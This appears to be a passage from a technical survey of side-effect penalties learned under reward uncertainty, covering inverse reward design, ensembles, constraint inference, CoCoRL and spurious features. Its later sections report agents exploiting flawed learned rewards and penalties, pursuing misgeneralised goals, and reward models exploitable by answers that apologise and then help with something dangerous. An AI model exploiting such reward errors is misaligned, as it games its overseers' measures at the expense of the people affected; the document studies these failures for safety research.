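Crossing risks a loss of 1.4 and going round risks 2.6, so the robot should cross. (If it may choose at random, it should cross with probability 0.65.) This calculation allows for the possibility that lava is treasure. If the designer rules that out by limiting the weight to between −1 and 0, going round risks only 0.6 and the robot avoids the lava. With this approach, the designer must still judge how good an unfamiliar object could be, as well as how bad.

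The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how much the missing feedback matters for the task. Lazzati and Metelli point out that in some problems this loss is too large for any policy to be acceptable, so the designer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. However, their algorithm only compares two given policies and does not do planning.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps are about 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The robot should reach the target quickly and avoid both grass and lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava on the test map, and compared it with the share for a robot that takes Alice's proxy literally.

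In the easiest condition, the robot has a separate indicator for each of the four terrains, including lava. The weight on the lava indicator is unknown after training, and the cautious robot avoids lava.

In another condition, two sensors each report whether a cell is dirt, grass or target. They always agree in training, but on the test map one reports grass for a lava cell and the other reports target. Alice's reward function may rely on only one sensor, but a function that relies on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot keeps both hypotheses. A lava cell scores well under one hypothesis and badly under the other, while a real target scores well under both, so the cautious robot heads for the real target, where the sensors agree.

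The other two conditions are more realistic, because the robot has no indicator for lava, only the 50 sensor values per cell. Alice wants the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In the raw condition, she fits these values directly to the sensor readings. Three kinds of terrain barely constrain most combinations of the 50 weights, so many reward functions are consistent with her proxy but assign different values to the sensor pattern that lava produces. The robot avoided lava about as well as when it had an indicator for it. This is the most impressive result in the paper, since nobody had told the robot that lava exists.

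In the remaining version, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and Alice assigns values to these labels. All the methods did much worse here. One lava cell mistaken for a target is enough to mislead the literal robot. If the classifier made this mistake with one lava cell in ten and the map had five lava cells, the chance of at least one false target would be 41%. The cautious robot's inference is harder because its candidate rewards are linear in the 50 sensor values, while the behaviour it has to explain comes from a planner that used the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those values. The robot has to find a linear reward that matches this behaviour while also working out how uncertain that reward is. In the raw version, matching the behaviour is easy because Alice's proxy is itself linear. The worse results with a classifier are discouraging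 because real systems commonly classify what they see before they plan.

Before the main experiment, the team compared several planners on the two conditions with indicators and kept the best, so its results there may somewhat overstate how well it works. The worlds are also tiny, and a program generated the proxies in the conditions with indicators, so these results don't show how people write rewards. The model assumes that Alice's mistakes are independent, which would be false for a designer who consistently forgets the same kind of harm.

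### Gold, mud and new features

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. Both have the same prior, and training gives the robot no evidence to distinguish them. For a feature with no evidence at all, the method amounts to the softer kind of default-deny, with a penalty of about 0.82 for every unfamiliar cell in the example above. Its advantage over a whitelist is that the robot itself identifies which features the evidence doesn't cover, even when they are unnamed combinations of sensor readings.

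*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated off-road vehicle. A person drove it through a part of a village that had no mud, almost always on asphalt and sometimes on grass. Each terrain's weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 possible reward functions. The vehicle computes a posterior over them and measures how uncertain each weight is on a scale from 0 to 1. If a weight's uncertainty reaches a threshold, the vehicle uses the lowest value, −2. Otherwise it uses the average.

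They tested the vehicle five times on each of three routes with mud, using two different priors. The baseline was standard inverse reinforcement learning, which left mud at its starting weight of 0 and so ranked mud above grass, which had a weight of −0.304.

| Route | Time in mud: standard method | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Path length: standard method | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
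| 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 465 | 455 | 493 |

The vehicle avoided mud on two routes, although this made its path on route 2 more than 60% longer. The rule for uncertain weights was not why it avoided mud, because the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, both below the threshold of 0.99. The vehicle therefore used the average weight for mud, which was −0.687 with the uniform prior and −1.253 with the informed one. The four permitted weights average −0.5 before any evidence, so mud looked bad largely because the range contains more negative numbers than positive ones. If the weights had run from −1 to 2, mud would have started at +0.5.

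Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have activated the rule, but with the uniform prior the rule would also have given grass −2. The person's driving had shown some reluctance to use grass, and the rule would have treated grass the same as mud. The robot also needed an indicator for mud from the start and received perfect terrain labels from the simulator, which corresponds to the easiest condition in Lavaland.

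Other successors use more evidence to fill the gap. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as observations of the true reward. If even one environment has lava on an otherwise good route, the lava weight no longer depends on the prior alone.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the robot ask Alice to choose between reward functions. In the paper's example, she wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward function correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The robot can't tell how she feels about them either, because it can only infer from her reward function which flight is best. It therefore offers her two reward functions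 that ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, so her choice shows how much she minds flying overnight. In simulations with small sets of options, this method did better than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

The trick works because the training list contained an overnight flight that wasn't the best choice. If the list had contained no overnight flights, the weight a reward function put on them would not have affected how it scored the list, and no comparison would have revealed Alice's preference. Lava was likewise absent from training, so comparisons on the training data can't show what weight to give it.

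In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot therefore asks about the environments where it works. It collects these environments in batches, asks about each batch and updates its posterior before the next one. In one experiment on 12-by-12 grids, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The robot needed about 40 updates to reach the best possible performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

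This suggests that the robot needs little extra teaching to handle new features, but the number of updates is odd. Two questions on each of five environments make ten updates per batch, so 40 updates end with the fourth of six batches, before the last new features should have appeared. A possible explanation is that the robot chooses from a fixed set of candidate reward functions. Once evidence about old features has eliminated all but one candidate, that candidate also supplies the weights for features the robot has never encountered. The weights in such a set aren't independent, so evidence about old features moves the robot's beliefs about a new feature away from its prior. People's real preferences may not come from any such set, and all the answers in the experiment came from a program that knew the true reward.

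Liampas compared a worst-case planner with one that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected reward. A multiple of 1 worked best of the four settings he tried. A large multiple can lead to absurd choices. If one action always earns −1 and another averages 5 with a variance of 1, a multiple of 100 gives them scores of −1 and −95, so the robot picks the first. Liampas also saw cautious robots stay near their starting point and ignore the goal, a problem he calls "blindness to success".

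The most recent work in this line uses the uncertainty to choose what to ask a person rather than what to avoid. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robot arms that learn from demonstrations in which the person neglected some features, such as how close a coffee cup comes to someone. Their robot sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what the demonstrations suggest about the well-taught features, discards what they suggest about the neglected ones, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the most favourable case. It also recovered the reward significantly better in a study with 12 people.

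Discarding misleading evidence about neglected features follows the same reasoning as discarding Alice's weight for lava. But the robot plans with the average of its posterior, which starts at 0 for a neglected feature, so it treats the feature as harmless until the person answers. The features classed as irrelevant are a greater concern for side effects. A language model picks them out from the task description, and the robot then holds their weights near zero, much as default-allow would. A harm that nobody associates with the task could easily end up among them. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that sorting errors carry over into the robot's beliefs, and they assume that someone has supplied the list of candidate features.

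### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these methods need a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of these three values is unlikely to match Alice's preferences about every kind of terrain.

The robot may then be wrong without being uncertain. If the box-pushing robot receives only the brightness x of a surface, 15 − 25x is the only straight line that fits its three labels, so it keeps just that line even if it keeps every line consistent with them. That line gives the drawings a penalty of −7.5. Since the robot has no other hypothesis, planning for the worst one still makes it drag the box across the paper.

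A richer set of hypotheses brings the uncertainty back. Every curve of the form

15 − 25x + c(x − 0.2)(x − 0.4)(x − 0.6)

fits the three labels, because the added term is zero at each of them. At the brightness of the drawings, 0.9, it contributes 0.105c. The penalty for the drawings is then −7.5 if c = 0, 3 if c = 100 and 97.5 if c = 1,000, and the prior on c determines how seriously the robot takes each of these.

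## Measuring uncertainty when the penalty is a neural network

The curve through the three brightness labels had only one undetermined number, so the robot could list the alternatives and give each a probability. A network that reads camera images has at least thousands of weights and often billions. In principle, the robot could give a probability to every setting of those weights, and the spread of the resulting penalties for the drawings would measure how much uncertainty remains after the feedback.

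A neural network has far too many possible weight settings to evaluate them all. If each weight could take only ten values, a model with four weights would have 10,000 settings, but a network with 10,000 weights would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Converting fit into probability also requires an integral over all the settings, which has no closed form for a network. Researchers therefore replace the exact posterior with an approximation that needs less computation and still gives a measure of uncertainty. For side effects, the most important estimate is the one it gives for an input unlike anything in training.

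### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same feedback from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Suppose three networks have learned from camera images of rugs, doormats and bare floor. The robot then sees the rug again, followed by the drawings and some floorboards varnished an hour ago.

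| Surface | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Correct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rug | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 10 |
| drawings | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 10 |
| wet varnish | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 30 |

A cautious planner might add two standard deviations to the average penalty, which gives 10.3 for the rug, 12.5 for the drawings and 0.3 for the varnish. Using the highest penalty from any network gives 10.2, 10 and 0.2. Under both rules, the robot avoids the drawings but goes through the varnish, where the networks agree more closely than on the rug.

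The three networks agree because they all learned from the same labels that smooth brown boards are harmless, and wet boards look much like dry ones. The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures how much the random choices in training affect the answer, which can be much less than the uncertainty that remains after training on those labels.

The model with one weight per surface is an extreme case, because no label changes w₄. If every member starts with w₄ = 0, or if the λ term pulls it there, the measured uncertainty about the drawings is 0. If the starting values vary widely, the members disagree, but only as much as the designer chose to spread those values. Large networks may have a similar problem. If their outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues found, the members could agree more closely as the input becomes less familiar.

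Adding networks to an ensemble removes only independent errors. Suppose each network has a 20% chance of giving a harmful new surface a penalty near 0. If their errors are independent, three networks would all miss it 0.8% of the time. If instead half of each network's errors have a common cause, because one harmful surface in ten looks just like something harmless in the training data, all three would miss 10.1% of harmful surfaces, and a hundred networks would still miss 10%. Varying the architecture or the training examples can make the errors more independent, but the training data would still have no label for wet varnish.

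Planning makes shared errors worse, because the robot searches for routes with low predicted penalties, and a surface wrongly rated as harmless lowers a route's predicted penalty. If each of 100 candidate routes independently has a 1% chance of containing such a surface, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

The same reasoning applies to the reward models used to train language models, which are networks fitted to people's comparisons of answers. If the reward models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons, they are likely to share mistakes. Training a language model against them is then a very large search for answers they all overrate. A good test of the ensemble would collect answers from the language model after that training, have people judge them, and check whether the reward models' scores varied widely where their average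 was wrong. Testing on a fixed collection of unfamiliar answers would miss the effect of the search.

### Dropout, distance and approximate posteriors

*Dropout* produces many predictions from a single network by switching off a random selection of its units for each one. The spread of these predictions serves as the estimate of uncertainty, and getting it takes much less computation than training several networks.

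Suppose dropout is applied to the inputs of the four-weight model, so that each input is off half the time and doubled when it is on. The best-fitting weight for the rug is 5, so the predicted penalty is 10 when the rug's input is on and 0 when it is off, however many people label the rug. If the weight for the drawings starts at 0, it never changes, so their predicted penalty is always 0. The robot is then very unsure about the rug and completely sure about the drawings. Real networks usually apply dropout to many internal units, whose effects partly average out, so they do better on familiar surfaces. But the spread of their predictions still depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, and it need not be large for a new object.

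Another approach measures the *distance* from a new input to the nearest training example. Raw images are a poor basis for this, since a shadow across a familiar rug changes thousands of pixels, so designers usually compare the values in one of the network's later layers. Say that layer describes a surface by two numbers, with the floor at (0, 0), the doormat at (3, 0) and the rug at (4, 3). Drawings at (1, 6) are 4.2 away from the rug, their nearest neighbour, and the robot can treat anything further than 1 as unfamiliar. (Conformal prediction, which a later section covers, can set such a threshold from held-back examples.)

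An advantage of distance is that it doesn't depend on networks giving different predictions. But the network might map the wet varnish to (0.2, 0.1), only 0.22 from the floor. Its later layers were trained to predict penalties for dry surfaces, which didn't require keeping information about wetness.

*Variational inference* is closer to the original idea. It picks a simple family of probability distributions and finds the member that best approximates the posterior. The four-weight model needs no approximation. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 5 and the label noise has a standard deviation of 1, ten labels for the rug correctly reduce the uncertainty about its weight to 0.32 and leave the uncertainty about w₄ at 5.

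For networks, the simple family often treats the weights as independent, which can hide uncertainty. Suppose every rug in training was red, so ten labels determine only that the weights for "rug" and "red" add up to about 10. With the same prior as before, the exact posterior puts each weight at about 5, give or take 3.5, but the best approximation with independent weights shrinks that margin to 0.32. A robot that uses this approximation will be confident about a red blanket when it should be unsure.

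Even a faithful posterior isn't always useful, as Izmailov and colleagues found with foggy images.

### Uncertainty about inferred constraints

Researchers who infer prohibitions from demonstrations have used several of these ideas. Their problem is hard even without a neural network, because there are so many possible sets of prohibitions. A 15-by-15 grid in which any of the 225 cells may be forbidden has 2²²⁵ possible sets of forbidden cells, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷.

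Papadimitriou and others developed a Bayesian method, described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, that samples possible sets of forbidden cells. For each set, the method works out how an expert would plan if those cells were forbidden, then calculates how probable the demonstrations would be. Averaging over the samples gives each cell a probability of being forbidden. Forbidding a cell far from any sensible route hardly affects the demonstrations, so that cell's probability correctly stays near the prior. However, the sampling becomes intractable in continuous spaces, and the method was tested mainly on discrete ones.

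For continuous spaces, a variational method from 2023 trains a network to output the uncertainty directly. For each state and action, the network returns two positive numbers, α and β, which define a *Beta distribution* over how acceptable the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1, all values are equally probable, and with α = 90 and β = 10, they cluster around 0.9. Training makes the demonstrations probable while keeping the distributions close to a prior.

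The formula that Liu and colleagues give for this method adds up the distance from the prior only over the state–action pairs in the training data. Where there are no data, the formula therefore doesn't push the approximation towards the prior, although an exact posterior would return to it. For the drawings, the network extrapolates α and β, so the estimate of uncertainty is no more reliable there than the estimate of the penalty.

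#### Choosing a level of confidence

The variational method uses the average of the Beta distribution, which doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a low quantile instead. They interpret the scale as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. With a desired confidence of 90%, the method takes the value that the true share exceeds with probability 0.9:

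| α | β | Average | Value used at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A trained network compares the new trajectory with each demonstration and adds a fraction to α and a fraction to β. More demonstrations therefore increase α and β and make the constraint less restrictive. Ideally, the network would add almost nothing for a trajectory that resembles none of the demonstrations, which would leave the cautious 0.10 in the top row. But it may add more because of a resemblance that doesn't matter.

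Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks, running every experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that broke a constraint fell below 30% for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum on which every method struggled, so setting a confidence level does not guarantee that the method will reach it. In a test with a walking robot and 150 demonstrations, both violations and reward fell as they raised the confidence in steps from 30% to 90%.

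The method also helps users decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. They collect more if the constraint at their chosen confidence is too strict for the robot to earn the reward they need. At 80% confidence, the walking robot earned more with 300 demonstrations than with 100, and kept violations below 20% in both cases. This is a sensible way to check whether there are enough demonstrations for the present task, but it can't detect whether they all came from rooms without drawings.

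#### Filling the gaps with generated data

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing data. A robot on a slippery floor may slide into a forbidden cell by chance, even if it knows exactly which cells are forbidden. To account for chance, the method predicts the whole distribution of future costs and plans against the high-cost end.

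For missing data, they use dropout to obtain several versions of the constraint network and compute

uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy here measures how undecided a prediction is, from 0 bits for a certain yes or no to 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. Suppose three versions give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the robot may cross the drawings. The average probability, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, and the individual entropies average 0.65 bits. The uncertainty is the difference, 0.35 bits. If all three versions gave 0.5, the uncertainty would be 0, because the formula measures how much the versions disagree, not how undecided each one is. It would also be 0 if all three wrongly gave 0.98 for the wet varnish, so the formula can't detect an error that all the versions share.

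Xu and Liu then train the network to reduce this number. They generate extra trajectories with two other networks, one trained to imitate the expert's recorded routes and the other to imitate the learner's. Trajectories that imitate the expert count as allowed, and those that imitate the learner count as forbidden.

Their main grid-world results, with a 1% chance of a random move at each step, were:

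| Share of trajectories that broke a constraint | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment of uncertainty | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| variational method | 35% | 33% | 45% |
| Xu and Liu | 13% | 9% | 34% |

Their method also earned more reward than these two on all three maps. It generally did better in five simulated robot tasks, and it earned the most reward in a highway task while keeping violations fairly low. On one of the grids, the generated routes removed unnecessary prohibitions that an earlier method had placed on cells just because the expert hadn't visited them.

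These are substantial improvements, but the tests added noise to the movements and did not introduce new kinds of object. The generated labels also contain no new human judgement. The expert's generator is rewarded for ending where an expert trajectory ended, so only the path's resemblance to the recorded routes keeps it acceptable along the way. If the generator produced a path across something people don't want crossed, training on that path would make the versions agree that it was acceptable, and the measured uncertainty would fall without any new information about the object.

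Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, have a stronger reason for their synthetic labels. Their method learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the state, then constructs nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. Because the expert did not choose this behaviour, it probably breaks a constraint, so the method can use it as an unsafe example without any robot carrying it out. In simulated control tasks, they report better safety than existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset. However, the examples stay near the demonstrations, because the method learns the effects of actions from those same demonstrations. A higher-reward path may also contain only one forbidden step among many harmless ones.

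#### Limiting the value of undemonstrated states

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), the agent learns the value Q(s, a) of each action without inferring a constraint. Training keeps this value low outside the demonstrations.

A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones. The agent receives the logarithm of this probability as a safety reward, which is −0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.01. The less a state resembles the demonstrations, the more this reward replaces the task reward. The method also looks up the closest demonstrated state and uses its estimated value as an upper limit. If the limit is 6 and the agent's estimate is 9, training pushes the estimate down, but an estimate of 4 can stay. (The printed formula selects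 the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. The surrounding text describes the closest.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that undemonstrated actions can't be worth more than demonstrated ones if a yes-or-no test decides whether a state is safe. The proof doesn't cover a discriminator that returns probabilities, so they add this limit as a term in training.

They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and trained every method three times:

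| Task | Cost: unconstrained agent | Cost: variational method | Cost: new method | Reward: unconstrained agent | Reward: variational method | Reward: new method | Reward: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a goal | 49 | 63 | 34 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| circling within boundaries | 392 | 5 | 29 | 58.8 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| pressing buttons | 299 | 35 | 70 | 19.5 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
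| pushing an object | 245 | 56 | 57 | 1.5 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The cost counts safety violations, and the human demonstrators had a cost of 0 on every task. The new method reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent but never came close to the humans. On the last two tasks it also ended with a negative reward. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the upper limit in the goal task, the average cost was a little lower, at 29 instead of 34, but it varied far more between runs. With three runs each, the limit's effect on the average is hard to judge, but the limit seems to make the cost more consistent.

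For a new object, the limit is only as reliable as the comparison it is based on. Every state has a closest demonstrated state, even if the two have little in common, so the limit for a floor covered with drawings might come from a bare floor. The discriminator may detect the difference, but it is trained to separate demonstrated states from those the agent visited in training. If neither group contained drawings, its output for them is also an extrapolation.

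### Certifying mixtures of safe behaviour

*CoCoRL*, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoids estimating uncertainty. It certifies the behaviour that the demonstrations prove safe and excludes everything else. The method describes a policy by its expected discounted feature totals, f(π), and assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these totals with an unknown upper limit:

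J(π) = φ·f(π) ≤ ξ

The weights φ here are unrelated to the lists of surface features above. If two policies stay within the limit ξ, so does any mixture of them. A mixture that follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise has J = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂), which can't exceed ξ if neither J(π₁) nor J(π₂) does. The *convex safe set* contains every policy whose feature totals equal those of some mixture of the demonstrations, so it can include policies that use a route nobody demonstrated.

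Suppose the features count the rug cells and doormat cells that the box crosses, without discounting, and people have demonstrated three acceptable trips with totals of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). CoCoRL certifies a plan with totals of (1, 1) because it matches a mixture of a quarter of the first trip, half of the second and a quarter of the third. A plan with totals of (2, 2) lies outside the triangle formed by the three trips. It might be acceptable if people limit rugs and doormats separately. But if they limit total harm to 20, counting 10 for each rug cell and 5 for each doormat cell, all three trips are acceptable and this plan, with a total of 30, is not.

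The paper proves that no method can certify a larger set of policies as safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the set, there are constraints and rewards under which every demonstration would have been optimal and the policy would be unsafe.

The guarantee still holds when the goal changes, because the proof doesn't use the reward. It also holds when the environment's dynamics change, as long as the costs depend on the same features in the same way and the robot recalculates its totals for the new environment. Copying a demonstrated policy is less reliable after such a change, because the same actions may produce different totals.

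The guarantee fails for the sliding rug if the features count only rug cells, because crossing one now also brings down a lamp. It holds if "lamp broken" is a feature. Every demonstration has a total of 0 for that feature, so every mixture of them does too, and CoCoRL certifies no plan that might break a lamp. Likewise, CoCoRL certifies no plan that drags the box across the drawings if they have their own feature. Without that feature, such a plan can have totals of (0, 0) and be certified.

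A feature that is 0 in every demonstration also makes the safe set flat in that direction. The software then builds the set in fewer dimensions and projects it back. It must hold that feature at 0 when it does this, because dropping the feature would remove the protection.

The theorem also assumes that the feature totals are known. For totals estimated from recordings, the paper gives a number of recordings that is enough to keep any excess over the limits below ε with high probability. For three features, one constraint, ten demonstrated policies, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 160 recordings of each policy for ε = 1 and about 16,000 for ε = 0.1. All the demonstrations must also be safe, because if someone ruins a rug in one of them, the method will certify ruining it as safe.

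The experiments tested transfer on 10-by-10 grids that limited how often the agent could enter certain cells. CoCoRL stayed safe with new goals, and also when the random moves that had occurred 20% of the time in training were removed. None of the methods that inferred rewards learned safe policies. Idealised imitation was safe with new goals but not when the random moves were removed.

In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to drive straight on. In another test, the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. Every policy CoCoRL found within the safe set was in fact safe, and CoCoRL earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the set was sometimes too small for the planner to find a policy in it, so the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. The designers had supplied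 the features, including indicators for crashing and leaving the road, and these covered every harm in the tests.

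## Penalties that track the wrong feature

In the driving test, the designers knew which features mattered and supplied them. A robot that has to infer from labels which features matter can learn the wrong one and still agree with every label it has.

Suppose a robot sweeps village paths, and people have judged some of the things it knocked over. A vase costs 10, and a stone or a fallen branch costs nothing. Every vase was blue, fragile and someone's property, while the stones and branches were none of these. At least four penalties fit the labels perfectly, because the 10 could apply to anything blue, anything vase-shaped, anything fragile or anything owned. They disagree about new objects:

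| New object | "Blue" | "Vase-shaped" | "Fragile" | "Owned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone's clear glass bowl | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| someone's blue plastic vase | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| wild flower | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| blue ball that nobody owns | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a linear model with one weight per property, the labels fix only the sum of the four weights, as with the red rugs. Ridge regression splits that sum evenly, so each weight is about 2.5. The glass bowl then gets a penalty of 5 and the plastic vase 7.5, so the robot is more careful with the vase, even though the vase would survive the fall.

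If the robot can ask about only one of these objects, it should ask about the bowl. Two of the four penalties apply to the bowl, so either answer eliminates two. Asking about any other object would split the penalties three to one, leaving 2.5 on average if all four are equally probable. After the bowl, one more question is enough to narrow the penalties to one. That question should be about the flower if people mind losing the bowl, and about the ball if they don't.

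This assumes that one of the four penalties is right. People may object only to losing objects that are both fragile and owned, which would include the bowl but not the flower or the plastic vase. The robot would need a third question to find this out. If any rule about the four properties is possible, the robot must ask about each of the 14 combinations missing from training. It could also keep all four penalties and use the highest, much like the Lavaland robot whose two sensors disagreed, but it would then avoid everything in the table, including the ball.

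### Spurious features and wrong levels of abstraction

Suppose people mind exactly when the robot breaks something fragile and owned. "Blue" is then a *spurious feature*, because it coincided with harm in training, but breaking the vase is just as bad if someone paints it red. "Glass vase" is too narrow. Everything it covers is worth protecting, but it leaves out other fragile, owned things. "Fragile" is too broad, since it includes the ice on a puddle, which nobody owns.

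| Penalty applies to | Fault | Harm it misses | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue things | spurious feature | clear glass bowl | blue ball |
| glass vases | category too narrow | clear glass bowl | none |
| fragile things | category too broad | none | ice on a puddle |

The robot also discovers these faults in different ways. It can learn that "fragile" is too broad from a single harmless puddle, and it will encounter many puddles. But it learns that "glass vase" is too narrow only if it breaks a bowl or asks about one.

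### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments on rewards have shown both kinds of fault. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that were trained with a correct reward but learned to pursue something else. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

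In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze was tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour counted for more than shape. A sweeping robot with a similar network might well identify vases by their blue colour rather than their shape, though a single maze experiment is limited evidence. In a further game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals like these when the substitutes are easier to learn than the real goal or bring success more often.

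The CoinRun agent had two networks that trained together on the same reward but came to track different things. One estimated how much reward lay ahead. Its estimates were highest at the wall beside the coin's usual place, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The other network chose the agent's moves, and it simply moved the agent right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it every time it got there, 114 times in all.

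This matters for penalties whenever a network learns its behaviour by practice. Even with a perfect penalty, a robot that has only encountered vases on the left of the path may learn to keep right instead of avoiding vases. A robot that uses the penalty to plan each new route, like the box-pushing robot, doesn't have this problem, so its failures can only come from the penalty.

### Rewards that pass their tests

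A learned reward can depend on the wrong feature, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls *reward confusion*. The main evidence comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained a network to predict which of two recorded attempts at a task was better. A program labelled the better attempt in each pair using the true reward. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recordings. They then trained a simulated robot with the learned reward for a million steps.

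| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The practice itself had worked. In the reaching task, the learned reward scored the robot's bad behaviour at 45.0 and good behaviour at 3.4.

In that task the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward did not depend on speed, but speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recordings. The spinning robot reached speeds far outside the range in those recordings. Removing the irrelevant inputs drastically improved its performance.

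The feeding robot made a subtler mistake. It used a relevant feature in the wrong way, so removing irrelevant inputs didn't help. Suppose the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, then 5 cm in front, then at the mouth, then 15 cm behind it. The distances are 20, 5, 0 and 15, and the signed differences are 20, 5, 0 and −15. Rewarding lower values of either measure ranks the first three positions in the same order, but only the signed difference ranks the fourth position best. Few recordings included positions behind the head, and the network learned the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face.

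In the scratching task, the network failed at abstraction. It had every input it needed but couldn't combine them into the category of a successful scratch, which requires contact at the right place, some movement since the last contact and limited force. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added a single input, "scratched", that was true when all these conditions held.

Increasing the training data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at scratching only from 0% to 1%. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the recorded states but less closely on the states the robot later visited. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the recorded behaviour, but the robot exploited errors in that penalty too. In a preliminary test, they repeated the whole process 50 times, adding comparisons of the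 robot's newest behaviour each time, and performance remained poor. This casts doubt on whether further rounds of questions would clear up the confusion, although the rounds were short.

### Cues in the feedback about language models

The reward models used to train language models have much the same problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how they often learn to favour longer or more neatly formatted answers because these traits went with better answers in the training comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds an overly agreeable tone to the list.

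*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such cues in RewardBench 2, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with a precision of 1.00, meaning the cue was right every time it appeared. A reward model could do well on those examples by looking for apologies, but it would then be easy to mislead with an answer that apologises and then helps with something dangerous. The search did not use a reward model, so it shows only that the shortcut is available.

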